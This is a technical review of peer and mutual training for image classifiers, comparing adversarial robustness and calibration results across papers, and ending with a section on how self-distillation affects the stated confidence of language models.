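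That shared loss also makes plain adversarial training a poor baseline, because the peers have a partner and also use a different loss. MART is a closer comparison, though it differs from mutual adversarial training in other ways. The peers' lead under PGD shrinks against MART to about three or four points on CIFAR-10 and less than one point on CIFAR-100, where they are also about 1.5 points more accurate on original images.

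The peers did better than MART against attacks that neither network had trained on. On CIFAR-10, the first peer classified 46.27% of images correctly when the attacker added simulated fog, compared with 41.80% for MART. When the attacker warped the image, the first peer scored 56.73% and MART scored 51.74%. Both leads are larger than the lead over MART under PGD.

Pairs of WideResNets gained about as much accuracy under PGD attack as the smaller networks did. On CIFAR-100, they were also more accurate on original images than a WideResNet trained alone (about 62% versus 60.76%). The method therefore does not always reduce accuracy on original images.

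Liu and colleagues also extended the method to three kinds of attack. One limits the largest change to any pixel, as in the experiments so far, and the other two limit different measures of the total change. They trained a specialist network against each kind and a generalist against all three. For each attacked image, the generalist learned to match the soft output of that attack's specialist on the original image.

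In one version, the generalist trained on whichever attack was worst for each image. It classified 48.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under every attack, compared with 34.9% for a single network trained the same way. The best alternative, a single network trained on a combined attack, reached 47.0%. The generalist was also more accurate on original images, at 84.5% compared with 81.1%.

### Robust and ordinary partners

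Liu and colleagues tested how four kinds of partner affect a network trained on attacked images. The partner was either robust or ordinary, and it was either trained at the same time or already trained and kept fixed. Robust partners led to higher robust accuracy, and ordinary partners to higher accuracy on original images. Two robust networks trained together were the most robust, ahead of a robust student with a fixed robust teacher. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which each network teaches its peer better as it becomes more robust. These results are stronger evidence that a peer still in training helps than the comparison with plain adversarial training, because the classification loss is the same in all four cases.

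Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz had already studied one robust and one ordinary network in detail. In *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2020), the robust network $G$ trains on attacked images and the ordinary network $F$ on originals:

$$L_G = (1-\beta)\, H\big(y, G(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,G(x+\delta)\big)$$

$$L_F = (1-\beta)\, H\big(y, F(x)\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(G(x+\delta)\,\|\,F(x)\big)$$

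The attacker chooses $\delta$ to make the whole of $L_G$ as large as possible, so it looks for changes that cause a wrong answer and also for changes that make the two networks disagree. The results for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 depend on the weight on the partner:

| Weight on partner | Robust network, original images | Robust network, PGD | Ordinary network, original images | Ordinary network, PGD |
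|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.33% | 50.62% | 94.88% | 2.90% |
| 0.9 | 84.87% | 55.12% | 90.12% | 10.85% |
| 1.0 | 10.00% | 0.00% | 10.00% | 0.00% |

The ordinary network gained some robustness from its partner, even though it never trained on attacked images. It gained about as much as students of a fixed robust teacher kept in Goldblum's experiments at similar label weights, so labels on ordinary images seem to harm robustness when networks learn from peers as well as from fixed teachers. The robust network became more robust as the weight on its ordinary partner rose to 0.9, presumably because it kept training on attacked images throughout.

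With all the weight on matching the partner, both networks fell to 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. Two untrained networks could match each other perfectly by giving the same output for every image, and only the labels prevent this. A fixed teacher can replace the labels completely because it has already been trained to distinguish the classes. Liu and colleagues also found that robustness rose with the weight on the partner and then dropped rapidly. They used images held out from training to choose weights of 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 0.45 for CIFAR-100.

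In the main results, Arani and colleagues' robust ResNet-18 reached 53.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 52.15% for TRADES. With a WideResNet, the two methods were equally robust. On ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 2/255, their method raised robust accuracy from 42.36% with adversarial training alone to 44.29%, and accuracy on original images from 65.70% to 68.20%. Liu and colleagues tested only on the small CIFAR images.

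Liu and colleagues overstate their advantage over this method on CIFAR-100. They list a robust accuracy of 27.32% for its ResNet-18, but in Arani's paper that is the figure for a WideResNet, and the ResNet-18 reached 29.74%. With the correct figure, the advantage of two robust peers falls from about five percentage points to between two and three.

### Attacks built on one peer

Peers that learn from each other might acquire the same weaknesses, so an attack on one would work on both. Liu and colleagues checked this by building PGD attacks on one network and testing the altered images on another. The last column gives the range for attacks built on three networks trained alone, one each with adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

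| Network attacked | Attack built on itself | Attack built on its peer | Attack built on a separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer 1, CIFAR-10 | 57.16% | 63.49% | 62.50–63.10% |
| Peer 2, CIFAR-10 | 56.35% | 63.92% | 62.11–63.03% |
| Peer 1, CIFAR-100 | 31.99% | 37.61% | 38.11–40.62% |
| Peer 2, CIFAR-100 | 32.41% | 38.36% | 38.51–41.41% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks built on a classifier's co-trained partner did slightly less damage to it than attacks built on a separately trained network. Training together had not made the two networks effectively identical or unusually vulnerable to attacks built on each other. On CIFAR-100, attacks built on the partner did more damage than attacks built on any other network except the classifier itself, but by at most three points.

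The peers still share weaknesses. An attack on the first CIFAR-10 network lowered the second one's accuracy by about 18 points, compared with about 26 for a direct attack. Most of the damage carried over, as it does between robust networks trained separately. Each attack targeted only one network, and an attack designed to fool both would probably do better. The peers began from different random weights, so the result may not hold for two copies of one trained model.

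### Results under AutoAttack

Liu and colleagues checked for gradient masking, the fault that made defensive distillation look robust. PGD did more damage than a single-step attack, and attacks using the network's own gradients did more damage than attacks built on other networks. Both results are expected if there is no severe masking. But these checks can't rule out a smaller bias in PGD, and the paper reports no results under AutoAttack, which had been available since 2020.

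Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) do report such results for a similar method in *CAT*. They also trained two robust networks together, but used a different form of adversarial training for each. They had noticed that networks trained by different methods disagreed on about a fifth of test images, and expected that each could learn from the other. The peer sees the attacked image, not the original, and its output gets 95% of the weight in training. Training collapsed when they removed the other 5%, as it did for Arani and colleagues.

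Under AutoAttack, Liu, Lau and colleagues' two ResNet-18 peers reached 51.02% and 50.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same network reached 49.21% when trained alone with TRADES and 47.55% with plain adversarial training. The peers were also slightly more accurate on original images. Their gain of just under two points over the best single network under AutoAttack is much smaller than the gain under PGD and close to the gain under C&W.

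These figures come from each network's best checkpoint. By the last epoch, the network with plain adversarial training had fallen to 41.57%, while the peers were still above 49%. A peer may therefore help more by protecting against overfitting than by raising peak robustness. The drop also suggests that a single network wouldn't have caught up by training for longer.

Independent tests gave mixed results. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *PeerAiD*, ran several methods under AutoAttack with ResNet-18, including CAT and a method of their own:

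| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 46.79% | 21.84% | 17.80% |
| TRADES alone | 49.35% | 23.69% | 16.90% |
| CAT (better of the two peers) | 50.06% | 25.93% | 15.19% |
| PeerAiD (student) | 52.57% | 27.33% | 21.67% |

On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the networks trained together were less robust than those trained alone. They were also less accurate on original images, so the training had gone badly in general. Liu, Kuang and colleagues claim gains on the same dataset, and different settings may explain the conflict. Still, training with a robust peer doesn't always help.

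In the same experiments, CAT beat PeerAiD on CIFAR-100 under 20 steps of PGD, by 31.44% to 29.69%, but lost to it under AutoAttack. Other rankings based on PGD, such as the one in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, could also change under AutoAttack.

### A peer that defends only its partner

PeerAiD addresses a problem with fixed teachers. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) showed that a robust teacher's answers get worse during distillation. The teacher learned to withstand attacks on itself, but the student needs guidance on images altered to fool the student, and these images become harder for the teacher as the student improves.

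Jung and colleagues replaced the teacher with a peer that starts untrained and learns from images that PGD alters to attack only the student. PGD alters each image to maximise the divergence between the peer's output on the original and the student's output on the altered version. Both networks learn to classify the altered image and to match each other's output on it. A further term keeps the student's outputs on the original and altered images close together.

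On CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 for both networks, the peer became very good at this one job:

| Guide | Original images | Attacks on the student | Attacks on the guide itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 75.63% | 69.19% | 0.00% |
| Fixed robust teacher | 57.30% | 39.46% | 24.15% |
| Fixed ordinary teacher | 75.48% | 43.05% | 0.00% |

The peer withstood far more of the attacks built on the student than the robust teacher did, and was as accurate on original images as an ordinary network. Its robust accuracy against those attacks was 69%, but PGD attacks that used the peer's own weights fooled it on every image tried. Jung and colleagues intend to use only the student, so this doesn't count against their method. It does show that one peer can become robust in an exchange that leaves the other defenceless, and that each network needs testing with attacks built on itself.

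It is unclear how much the student learns from the peer's soft outputs. The supplement to *PeerAiD* (2024) lists a weight of zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for the loss term that matches the student to the peer. If that weight is correct, the peer affects the student only by helping to choose the altered images. The zero may be a misprint, because the supplement also describes testing different temperatures for a distillation term in the student's loss on CIFAR-100.

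Across three datasets and two network sizes, the student beat the best competing method by 0.73 to 1.66 points under AutoAttack. Some of this lead comes from averaging the student's weights over the later part of training. Without averaging, the student's accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 21.67% to 20.00%, level with the best competitor, which did use averaging.

Training a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 took 30.5 hours with PeerAiD and 59.4 hours with CAT, which has to attack both networks. TRADES, which trains a single network, took 11.6 hours.

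### A student that improves its teacher

These methods all train both networks at the same time, but *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has them take turns. The student first learns from a fixed robust teacher through an existing adversarial distillation method. The student is then frozen while the teacher, which is larger and more robust, learns from it for 20 epochs. Finally, the improved teacher is frozen and the student trains for another 30 epochs.

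The risk lies in the middle stage, where the weaker network could pass its mistakes to the stronger one. To make the student's answers more reliable, Li and colleagues run an attack in reverse, altering each image within the usual limit so that the student is more likely to classify it correctly. On these helpful versions, the student was right more than 96% of the time on CIFAR-10. The teacher's loss is

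$$L_T = D_{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,T(x_{adv})\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(S(x_{inv})\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's soft outputs, $x_{inv}$ is the helpful version, and $x_{adv}$ is an image altered to make the teacher disagree with the student as much as possible. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.2 in the first cycle.

Li and colleagues also prove when a correct answer survives this kind of matching. Let $q$ be the student's soft output, $p$ the teacher's, and $m$ the student's margin, which is its probability for the right class minus its highest probability for a wrong one. If $m$ is positive and

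$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < \frac{m^2}{2}$$

then the teacher's top answer is also right. If the student gives the right class 0.7 and the nearest wrong class 0.2, for example, the margin is 0.5 and the divergence must be below 0.125. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which a divergence below $m^2/2$ means that no single probability differs by as much as $m/2$ between the two networks. The right class can't fall far enough, and no wrong class can rise far enough, for them to change places. Nothing in the proof depends on which network is stronger, so it applies equally to peers. It offers no protection on images that the student gets wrong.

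The teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step attack rose slightly, from 58.32% to 59.10%, and its accuracy on original images barely changed. The students' gains under AutoAttack were mostly below one point. A ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 27.80% to 28.19% with one form of distillation and from 28.17% to 29.00% with another. Robust accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between repeated runs in Arani's main CIFAR-10 experiment, so the smallest gains could be chance. A one-point gain on a ten-class version of TinyImageNet is five images out of 500, and with ARD distillation, the student lost a point instead.

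Longer training accounts for much of the improvement. For a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100, 30 more epochs with the original teacher raised robust accuracy from 25.55% to 26.15%, and improving the teacher beforehand raised it to 26.40%. In the middle stage, a weaker network's soft outputs were better for the teacher's robustness than correct labels. When the teacher learned only from labels in that stage, the ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy fell from 27.80% to 23.64%, although its accuracy on original images rose by about three points.

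Li and colleagues also tried updating both networks at once, which is closer to true peer training. The MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy was 26.30%, almost the same as when the networks took turns, but its accuracy on original images was 1.31 percentage points lower.

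## Calibration of image classifiers trained with a peer

Distillation acts directly on an image classifier's confidence, so peer training should affect calibration more readily than robustness, which changed little unless training also included attacked images. The main evidence comes from *BD-KD* by Amara, Sepahvand and colleagues (2022), who believed they were the first to report how online distillation affects calibration.

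### Fixed teachers and partners still in training

Amara and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a very small image classifier, on CIFAR-100 in four ways. In the first, it learned from a larger network that had finished training. In the other three, the two networks trained together, using mutual learning, Amara and colleagues' own BD-KD, or Qian and colleagues' SwitOKD, which pauses the larger network when it gets too far ahead. The larger network was a WideResNet, either WRN-16-8, which has about 40 times as many parameters as the ResNet-20, or the narrower WRN-16-6.

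| How the ResNet-20 trained | ECE with WRN-16-8 | ECE with WRN-16-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher | 0.121 | 0.119 |
| Mutual learning | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| SwitOKD | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| BD-KD | 0.025 | 0.024 |

Plain mutual learning, in which the networks train together, accounted for at least three quarters of the total reduction in ECE. The student of the fixed teacher was overconfident. Histograms in the supplement show that its average confidence was far above its accuracy and that many of its predictions had a confidence above 90%.

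It is not certain what the fixed-teacher figures represent. *BD-KD* describes them as ordinary distillation and labels them "Vanilla" in its table of ECE values. But the "Vanilla KD" column in its main accuracy table uses numbers from Qian and colleagues, whose "vanilla" networks trained alone on the labels. If the ECE table contains the same mistake, 0.12 would be the error of a network that had no teacher.

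The supplement also covers a MobileNet and a WRN-16-2 that trained together with a still larger WRN-16-10. Their ECE was 0.034 and 0.037 with SwitOKD, and 0.028 and 0.034 with BD-KD. BD-KD's advantage is much smaller here, and since Amara and colleagues don't report how much ECE varies between runs, the WRN-16-2's difference of 0.003 could be chance.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

Amara and colleagues attribute the results to softer targets. A large network that has finished training tends to be overconfident, and a student that matches it becomes overconfident too. A partner that is still training is less certain, so its outputs make softer targets. They didn't report the ECE of the larger networks, so their data can't confirm this.

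*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) provides better evidence, although only for fixed teachers. Kim, Park and colleagues divided a finished teacher's logits by 1.5 before distillation, which lowers its confidence but leaves its accuracy the same, because the top-ranked class doesn't change. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of a WRN-40-2 teacher fell from 0.112 to 0.030, and that of its WRN-16-2 student from 0.111 to 0.036. With a different pair, the student's ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.087. Nearly all of the original calibration error in both students was overconfidence. Both students also became slightly more accurate.

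Amara and colleagues used the same two designs in one experiment, where the WRN-16-2 reached an ECE of 0.032 with BD-KD. A finished teacher with softened outputs thus gave almost the same calibration as a partner still in training. The small gap means little because the two groups used different training settings. The comparison suggests that the softness of the targets matters more than whether the network supplying them is still learning.

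Kim and colleagues also show why an overconfident teacher is a poor source of soft outputs. They approximate its output as a mixture of a well-calibrated output $p_{cal}$ and the bare label $y$:

$$p \approx (1-k)\,p_{cal} + k\,y$$

where $k$ is the degree of overconfidence. If the distillation term has weight $\lambda$ and the label has weight $1-\lambda$, the label's effective weight becomes $1-\lambda+\lambda k$, and only $\lambda(1-k)$ remains for the calibrated output. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, the effective weight of the label rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

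Across 17 fixed teachers, the teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy did. For two student designs, calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in student accuracy, compared with 68% and 56% for teacher accuracy. These correlations don't show how well calibrated the students were.

A large partner's outputs also become less soft during training as they approach the labels. SwitOKD delays this by pausing the partner's training, using a threshold that it recalculates from each network's distance to the label. Pausing with this threshold raised a ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.91% to 73.47%, while fixed thresholds made almost no difference. Pausing evidently does little for calibration, however, since SwitOKD's ECE was only 0.001 to 0.002 below that of mutual learning in Amara and colleagues' tests.

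The size of the teacher may matter less than Amara and colleagues assume. In *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, Yang and Song (2021) blame the overconfidence of large teachers for their students' poor performance, but the ECE of their CIFAR-10 teachers stayed between 0.031 and 0.035 as depth increased from 34 to 152 layers. A well-calibrated teacher also doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student, which Huang (2026) illustrates in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* with a large teacher and a small student. If a small network copies a larger one's confidence but gets more answers wrong, it will be overconfident even when the larger network is not.

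### How BD-KD weights the two divergences

Forward KL tends to spread out the student's probabilities, and reverse KL tends to sharpen them. BD-KD uses both in the student's loss and chooses for each image which one counts more. Leaving out two constant weights, the loss is

$$L_s = H(y, p_s) + \tau^2\big[\delta_f\, D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s) + \delta_r\, D_{KL}(p_s\,\|\,p_t)\big]$$

Here $p_s$ is the student's output and $p_t$ the partner's. The temperature $\tau$ was 2 for the divergences and 1 for the label term. The algorithm sets the weights $\delta_f$ and $\delta_r$ by comparing the entropies of the two outputs. If the student's entropy is lower, meaning its output is more certain than its partner's, the forward term gets a larger weight, for example 2, and the reverse term keeps a weight of 1. Otherwise the weights are swapped.

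Suppose the partner's softened probabilities for "cat", "dog" and "lorry" are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the student's are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

1. The partner's entropy is 0.80 and the student's is 0.39, using natural logarithms.
2. The student is more certain than its partner, so $\delta_f = 2$ and $\delta_r = 1$.
3. The forward KL is 0.154 and the reverse KL is 0.117.
4. The bracket in the loss is therefore $2 \times 0.154 + 0.117 \approx 0.43$, and most of it comes from the term that pushes the student to spread its probabilities.

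If the student had instead given probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, its entropy would have been 1.03, and the rule would have doubled the reverse term to make the student more certain.

The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this rule, because it computes the student's entropy with base-2 logarithms and the partner's with natural ones. This inflates the student's entropy by 44%. A student with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.61, below the partner's entropy of 0.80, but the pseudocode would give 0.88 and double the wrong term. The supplement's formulas use the same logarithm for both networks, so this may just be a misprint. If the experiments used the pseudocode as printed, they favoured reverse KL more often than Amara and colleagues intended.

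The weighting rule seems to help. For the WRN-16-2 student with a WRN-40-2 partner, ECE was 0.032 with the rule and 0.046 when both divergences always had equal weight. Amara and colleagues report no mutual learning result for this pair, so it is unclear whether adding reverse KL without the rule would improve calibration.

The larger network has a different loss, with only one divergence, $D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s)$, which is reverse KL because the larger network is the learner. Amara and colleagues expected it to limit the larger network's overconfidence, but they measured only that network's accuracy. The rule for the student compares the student's uncertainty with the partner's without checking either network's confidence against its accuracy, so the rule can improve calibration only if the partner's uncertainty is a good guide to how often the student is wrong.

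### What the comparison leaves out

Amara and colleagues show no network that clearly trained alone, so it is hard to tell whether the fixed teacher made the ResNet-20 overconfident or only failed to correct it. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) measured ECE for other small networks on CIFAR-100, trained alone and with a fixed teacher. The networks trained alone had an ECE between 0.104 and 0.169. With a fixed teacher, ECE fell for five of six teacher–student pairs and stayed the same for one, and the final values were between 0.091 and 0.135. An ECE of 0.12 is therefore ordinary for a small network, with or without a fixed teacher.

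Mishra and colleagues weakened the teacher's influence by dividing the distillation loss by the number of classes. They found that the usual undivided loss gave higher accuracy but worse calibration, which supports the idea that strong influence from an overconfident teacher harms calibration. On CIFAR-10, even the divided loss slightly raised ECE for all three pairs they tested.

Calibration also improved considerably without a peer when the student trained on images that combined parts of two photographs, a technique called CutMix. The student's ECE on CIFAR-100 fell to between 0.031 and 0.061. That range includes the mutual learning results of Amara and colleagues, although the networks differed.

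Another missing comparison is with temperature scaling, in which the developer divides all of a trained network's logits by one number chosen on held-out images. This takes very little compute and leaves accuracy unchanged. Yang and Song used it to reduce the ECE of a 152-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 0.033 to 0.015. If it reduced the ECE of Amara and colleagues' ResNet-20s to similar levels, peer training would have little practical advantage for calibration.

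Amara and colleagues also tested only on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. Mishra and colleagues found that one student of a fixed teacher had an ECE of 0.096 on ordinary images, but between 0.166 and 0.188 on images with simulated frost, snow or blur. The same network trained alone did worse on those images, at 0.185 to 0.224. Peers could also lose much of their advantage on altered images.

Recent work measures calibration mostly in students of fixed teachers. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) measures the ECE of image classifiers trained this way. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that students with 198 million parameters have a low ECE, similar to the teachers'. There seem to be no measurements from 2025 or 2026 for image classifiers that train as peers. Even in *BD-KD*, the partners are very unequal, and all the ECE figures are for the smaller ones. Results for equal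 peers could differ, because neither network is more accurate or becomes confident much earlier than the other.

### Soft outputs as label smoothing

Research on self-distillation gives some idea of what to expect from peer networks. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) compare self-distillation with label smoothing, a standard way to reduce overconfidence by replacing the label with a softer target. For example, 0.85 of the probability goes to the right class, and the remaining 0.15 is spread evenly over all the classes or only the wrong ones. Label smoothing softens the target equally for every image, whereas in self-distillation the softness depends on how certain the teacher is about each image. At an infinitely high temperature, the teacher's outputs become uniform and the two methods are the same.

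Zhang and Sabuncu weighted the label 0.6 and the teacher 0.4, and chose the teacher's temperature so that the right class averaged about 0.85 in the combined target. If the teacher gives the right class 0.9 on an easy image, the target is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.96$. If it gives 0.3 on a hard image, the target is 0.72. They tested both methods on three sets of photographs with two kinds of network, repeating each experiment five times. Both methods lowered ECE compared with training on unsoftened labels, and self-distillation generally lowered it much more. The two methods' targets were equally soft on average, so the extra benefit came from how the targets varied between images.

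A third method, Beta smoothing, does not need a fully trained teacher. It ranks the images in each batch by the confidence of a running average of the network, and smooths the labels most for the images with the lowest confidence. In most experiments its ECE compared well with that of self-distillation. A network still in training can therefore help identify the images that deserve less confidence. This is encouraging for peers, since they are also still in training.

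Zhang and Sabuncu attribute much of the improvement in calibration to applying the temperature only to the teacher. Applying it to the student as well probably makes the student learn larger logits and become overconfident, as happened in defensive distillation. Plain mutual learning avoids this problem by using a temperature of 1 throughout. BD-KD used a temperature of 2 for both networks and still had the lowest ECE, so other factors can outweigh this effect.

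Mutual learning can also be written as label smoothing. The gradient of network 1's loss, $(p_1-y)+(p_1-p_2)$, equals $2\big(p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(y+p_2)\big)$, so the network trains towards the average of the label and its peer's output. If the peer gives the right class 0.8, the target is 0.9. Unlike a fixed teacher, the peer is also training, towards the average of the label and network 1's output. Both networks can match their targets exactly, with $p_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(y+p_2)$ and $p_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(y+p_1)$, only when both outputs equal the unsmoothed label.

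In theory, the smoothing between peers disappears if both networks can fit the training images perfectly. The small networks in *Deep Mutual Learning* didn't fit them perfectly, and their outputs on training images were still well spread out when training ended. Larger networks or longer training could bring peers' outputs closer to the bare labels and make the peers more overconfident. This prediction is based only on the loss, and testing it would require tracking the ECE of equal peers over a long training run.

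### Disagreement between peers

Calibration can also come from an ensemble, which averages the soft outputs of several networks and becomes less confident when they disagree. If one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 and another gives the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, and the user can see that the image is difficult. If training together leads both networks to give the wrong class 0.9, the average is also 0.9, and the user has no sign that the image is difficult.

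*DICE* (2021) concludes that mutual learning and related methods improve individual networks by making them more alike. *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers* (2019) measured the distance between peers' soft outputs on CIFAR-100. Two simpler online methods made individual networks more accurate but reduced this distance, which weakened the ensemble. The paper's own method gives each peer a different target, and the peers stayed almost as diverse as separately trained networks. Their ensemble also made fewer errors than one of separately trained networks. Codistillation adds its distillation term only once training is under way, partly to keep the networks different for longer.

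More disagreement isn't always better. *Corroborative Learning* (2026) points out that the amount of difference between networks doesn't show whether they have learned complementary things or one of them is wrong. The experiments on diverse peers also measured the ensemble's accuracy, not its calibration. Mutual learning may improve each network's ECE while making disagreement between the networks a less reliable warning of error.

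## Stated confidence in language models that teach themselves

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher has a hint, such as a worked solution, and can be sure of answers that the student would often get wrong. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that this teaches the student to be overconfident. In their main experiments, stated confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more, so the models ended up less overconfident than they began.

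### How the hint reaches the student

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods, both of which use reverse KL divergence and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student ends each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Training covers this number along with the rest of the text, so the student also learns to match the teacher's stated confidence.

The methods give the teacher different hints. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) uses a correct demonstration from the dataset. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) has the student attempt each question several times and uses an attempt that passed an automatic check.

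### Three propositions

Zhang and colleagues give three mathematical reasons to expect overconfidence. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also sees hint $z$. Suppose the student answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and two hints are equally common. The teacher's chance is 70% with the good hint and 10% with the misleading one.

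The first proposition is that the teacher's chance of success can't be computed from the question alone. The student sees the same question whichever hint the teacher has, so no single number can match both 70% and 10%. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average, 40%, which is also the student's own success rate. It is still wrong by 0.3 each time, which leaves an average squared error of 0.09 that training can't remove. In general,

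$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\big] > 0$$

where $g$ is any rule that uses only the question.

The second proposition is that a hint lowers the entropy of the teacher's output. If $A$ is the reasoning and answer, then

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much information the hint adds about $A$ beyond the question. With four equally likely solutions, the entropy is 1.39 nats. A hint that rules out two of them lowers it to 0.69 nats. A student that matches this teacher has to favour the remaining two solutions without seeing the hint that ruled out the others.

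The third proposition is that helpful hints bias the target upwards. Developers choose demonstrations and successful attempts as hints because they help. If training uses only the good hint from the example, the teacher succeeds 70% of the time, 30 percentage points more often than the student does alone.

The first and third propositions make different assumptions about the hints. The student's best guess equals its own success rate only if good and bad hints balance out, as in the example. In real training they don't, so a student that learned the teacher's average chance of success would be overconfident. The third proposition assumes that hints raise the teacher's success rate, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

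The propositions concern chances of success and the spread of the teacher's outputs, so they do not prove that stated confidence will rise. The student learns from the confidence number the teacher is likely to write, and experiments are needed to measure how closely that number follows the teacher's real chance of success.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

The experiments used two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, with about eight billion and seven billion parameters respectively. The science task was to answer multiple-choice chemistry questions. In the tool-use task, the model had to choose the right software function for a request and fill in its inputs.

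On the science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

- Before SDFT: $0.897 - 0.310 = 0.587$
- After SDFT: $0.972 - 0.491 = 0.481$

Confidence rose by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, so the gap narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The other comparisons went the same way:

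| Model and task | Gap in original model | Gap after SDFT | Gap after SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

The gap narrowed in all eight comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' data, although they write that distillation expands it. Expected calibration error (ECE) also fell in all four SDFT comparisons and all four SDPO comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on science, for example, it fell from 0.587 to 0.486 with SDFT.

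Their complaint is still partly right. Qwen3-8B was already far too confident on science questions, so its confidence should not have risen at all. If its confidence had stayed at 0.897 while its accuracy improved, the gap between the two would have been 40.6 points. Distillation therefore gave the models some unjustified confidence, but it raised their accuracy by more.

The smallest changes mean little. The tool-use accuracies of both models before and after SDFT are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test had only 68 questions. One answer would then change accuracy by about 1.5 points, more than the 0.4-point change in Qwen3-8B's gap.

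Zhang and colleagues also describe a "scaling law of miscalibration", meaning that more capable models remain overconfident. They tested twelve larger models on the chemistry questions without further training. Some were badly overconfident, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a mean confidence of 0.997 and an accuracy of 71.9%. But the most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, also had the lowest ECE (0.027), and the second most accurate, GPT-5.4, had the second lowest (0.080). A comparison of twelve models from different companies can't establish a law or isolate the effect of distillation.

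### Where the damage appears

Confidence is useful partly because it helps a user decide which answers to check. Zhang and colleagues measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones with strict pairwise ranking, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as failures, so a model that always states a confidence of 1.0 scores zero.

On tool use, SDFT reduced Qwen3-8B's ranking score from 0.396 to 0.085. The model's mean confidence was 0.996, so most right and wrong answers must have had nearly the same confidence, and many were probably tied at 1.0. The stated confidence had become almost useless for finding errors, although ECE had fallen slightly. The ranking score also fell for Olmo-3-7B on science, but it rose in the other two settings. With SDPO it rose in all four, so learning from a teacher with a hint doesn't always lower it.

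More consistent damage appeared when Zhang and colleagues changed the training task. They trained models with SDFT on one task and tested them on the other, then trained them on both tasks in sequence and tested them on the second:

| Model and test | ECE, original | ECE, trained on other task only | Ranking, original | Ranking, trained on this task | Ranking, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
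| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.307 | 0.387 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.396 | 0.085 | 0.000 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.492 | 0.574 | 0.488 | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.351 | 0.503 | 0.349 |

After training only on the other task, ECE was higher than in the original model in all four cases. The overconfidence gap also widened in all four, as Zhang and colleagues had claimed for distillation in general. Only Olmo-3-7B's change on science was large, at about eight points, and the other three were under one point.

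Training on both tasks left the ranking score below the original model's in all four cases, although the last difference is only 0.002. Qwen3-8B's score on tool use fell to zero. Each test used the task that the model had just learned, so the results show that calibration got worse on the new task. Zhang and colleagues call this "calibration forgetting", but the results don't show whether the model forgot its calibration on the old task.

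The propositions may not be the main explanation for the SDFT results. In the tool-use prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the demonstration shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". A teacher that copied this figure would teach the student to write 1.0 even if the hint contained no information about the answer. SDPO's hint is one of the model's own attempts, including whatever confidence it stated, which might be why SDPO didn't lower the ranking score. An SDFT run without a confidence figure in the demonstration would help separate copying from the effect of the hint, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

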